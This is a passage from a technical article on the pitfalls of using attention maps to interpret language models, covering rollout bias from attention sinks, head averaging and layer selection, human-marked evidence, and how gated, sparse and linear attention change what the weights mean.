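Raw attention appears to work well if only layer 1 is examined, but useless if only layer 3 is. Rollout's advantage over raw attention was much smaller in a pretrained model that classified film reviews, where the final layer's correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow.

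These models could attend in both directions. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in models that write from left to right, rollout will favour early tokens unless researchers correct for how many tokens can attend to each position. Sinks make this bias much worse. If every later token puts 0.8 of its weight on the first token in each layer, rollout moves 40% of the remaining share to the first token per layer. After ten layers, it attributes over 99% of every later token to the first one, even if the first token's value vectors contribute almost nothing.

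*AtMan* (2023) reports a different distortion in a text-generating model that also took images as input, where rollout produced large artefacts at the last two image patches. Rollout also does not account for which word the model was about to predict. Running it on unrelated inputs would expose patterns that come from position alone. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) presents its rollout scores as only an approximation of how information moves through the hidden states.

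### Averaging heads and choosing layers

Averaging over heads can hide a signal. Suppose one head puts 0.7 of its attention on the evidence before right answers and 0.3 before wrong ones, and another head does the reverse. Either head alone distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but their average is 0.5 in both cases. Dangal and Shakya list this as a limitation of their study, which averaged over all heads and layers. Plotting the heads separately would show the difference that the average hides.

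Picking the best layer or head creates the opposite risk, because a search over many candidates can find a signal where there is none. Kobayashi and colleagues show how much the choice of layer matters. They used attention in a German-to-English translation model to work out which German word matched each English word, either while the model read the English word or while it predicted it. These are the error rates, as percentages:

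| Method | While reading the word | While predicting the word |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, average over layers | 68.5 | 68.4 |
| Weights, best layer | 29.8 | 47.7 |
| Contributions, average over layers | 60.4 | 62.9 |
| Contributions, best layer | 25.0 | 41.4 |
| Contributions, layer with the largest ones | 25.0 | 83.0 |

Using the best layer instead of the average lowered the error more than using contributions instead of weights did. But identifying the best layer requires comparing the results with the correct answers. The last row uses a rule that doesn't need those answers. It selected the best layer in one setting and a very bad one in the other.

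A search for the attention head that best separates right answers from wrong ones can produce an impressive score by luck. Suppose none of a model's 1,024 heads carries any information about correctness, and a researcher tests each one on 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Each head's AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the heads vary independently, the best would reach about 0.63.

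Choosing the head on one set of questions and testing it on another removes this advantage. Researchers can also shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" and repeat the whole search to see how high the best score gets by chance. Rizwan and colleagues also set their criteria in advance for a planned test of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. An average sink share below 0.05 at every length would count as solving the problem, a share above 0.20 at any length would count as failure, and anything in between would be inconclusive.

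### Evidence that people mark

Jacovi and Goldberg warned that evidence marked by people shows what a model should use, which may not be what it did use. For example, Abnar and Zuidema gave a model a sentence of the form "here the [plural noun] differ in that the female", and the model had to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The verb's subject is "female", so the verb should be singular and an annotator would mark that word. The model wrongly predicted a plural. Replacing the earlier plural noun with a singular one flipped the prediction, so the model had relied at least partly on the wrong noun.

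Rollout gave that noun a relatively high score. Measured against the human annotation, this would count as an error, even though the noun did influence the model. A map that highlighted only "female" would have scored better but would not have shown the cause of the mistake.

Right answers can mislead in the same way. A model may complete "the key to the cabinets" correctly because it has learned to use the first noun. Overlap between its attention and the words people marked can't show whether it is using this shortcut or knows the grammar. Changing the marked and unmarked words separately would show which of them affect the answer. Testing the model on new sentences in which the first noun is not the subject would expose the shortcut, because the rule fails there.

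### Who can check the weights

All of these controls require access to the weights. For closed models, outsiders have to rely on what the developer reports.

Open models can still be hard to check because of their size. Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3 lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a context of one million tokens. Even at one byte per parameter, loading the model takes 2.8 terabytes of memory. Fast attention code discards the attention weights as it runs, and saving them all would be impractical for a million-token text, where one head's map has about 500 billion entries, or roughly a terabyte at two bytes each. A checker therefore has to decide in advance which heads and tokens to record, and that decision can bias the result in the ways described above.

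### Gated, sparse and linear attention

Newer designs change what the weights mean. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token. A head with nothing to contribute can close its gate instead of attending to a sink. In their experiments, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%.

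The gate acts after the softmax, so the attention map doesn't show it. If one head puts 0.6 on the evidence but has a gate of 0.05, the evidence enters its output at a strength of 0.03. Another head with a weight of 0.2 and a gate of 0.9 passes on 0.18, six times as much. Multiplying by one number per head is only an approximation, because the most effective version of the gate has a separate number for every entry of the output. A large sink in an ordinary model is a hint that a head is idle, but in a gated model that information is in the gate, so a checker who looks only at the weights will miss it. Detectors that depend on sinks, such as the one by Binkowski and colleagues, may also lose their signal.

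A model with gates can still have an attention sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that gates suppress sinks if they depend on the model's current hidden state, but not if they depend only on a token's position or identity. Rizwan and colleagues used gates of the first kind in their tiny models, and the first token's share of attention fell only from 0.316 to 0.261, well within the variation between runs. Their gates were still mostly open after brief training, with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the model by Qiu and colleagues.

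Sparse attention computes weights for only some of the earlier tokens. In many designs a separate step selects these tokens, so a weight of zero may mean that this step skipped a token, not that the head gave it a negligible score. Anyone checking the model's reasoning therefore needs a record of the selection as well as the weights. Even a fixed window of recent tokens affects attention sinks. In the models that Gu and colleagues trained with such windows, the sink stayed on the first token of the text. Once that token was outside the window, the first token inside the window did not usually become a sink.

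Linear attention goes further, because it doesn't compute separate weights at all when it runs. In its simplest form, researchers can still reconstruct them with a formula given in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026):

weight on token j = φ(q) · φ(kⱼ) / sum of φ(q) · φ(k) over all available tokens

Here q is the query, the k's are the keys, and φ is a fixed or learned function. The formula does not work for layers that edit their memory. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one such design, Kimi Delta Attention. For each new token, the layer looks up the value stored under the token's key, compares it with the new value, and writes only the difference. Older information also decays.

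Suppose a text gives an account balance as 100 and later corrects it to 80, and a layer stores both statements under the same key. When it reads the correction, the layer retrieves 100, adds −20, and returns 80 from then on. A map based on how well queries match keys would give both statements equal weight, although the first no longer affects the result.

Researchers can define substitutes for attention weights in these layers. Gu and colleagues did this for some of their alternative designs. Where scores could be negative, they took absolute values before dividing by the total. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) calculates sink scores for Mamba, a state-space model, and finds that they rise with depth. Maps made from these substitutes depend on the chosen definition, so two studies of the same layer could disagree about whether it has a sink.

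*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) explains that purely linear models are worse at finding information in long texts. In hybrid models, the full-attention layers may therefore do much of the long-distance lookup, which would make their maps especially informative. In Kimi K3, 24 of the 93 layers use full attention, and Rizwan and colleagues note that these layers are gated. Each layer in K3 also sets how much it takes from the outputs of earlier layers, so rollout's assumption that half of each vector carries over unchanged doesn't apply.
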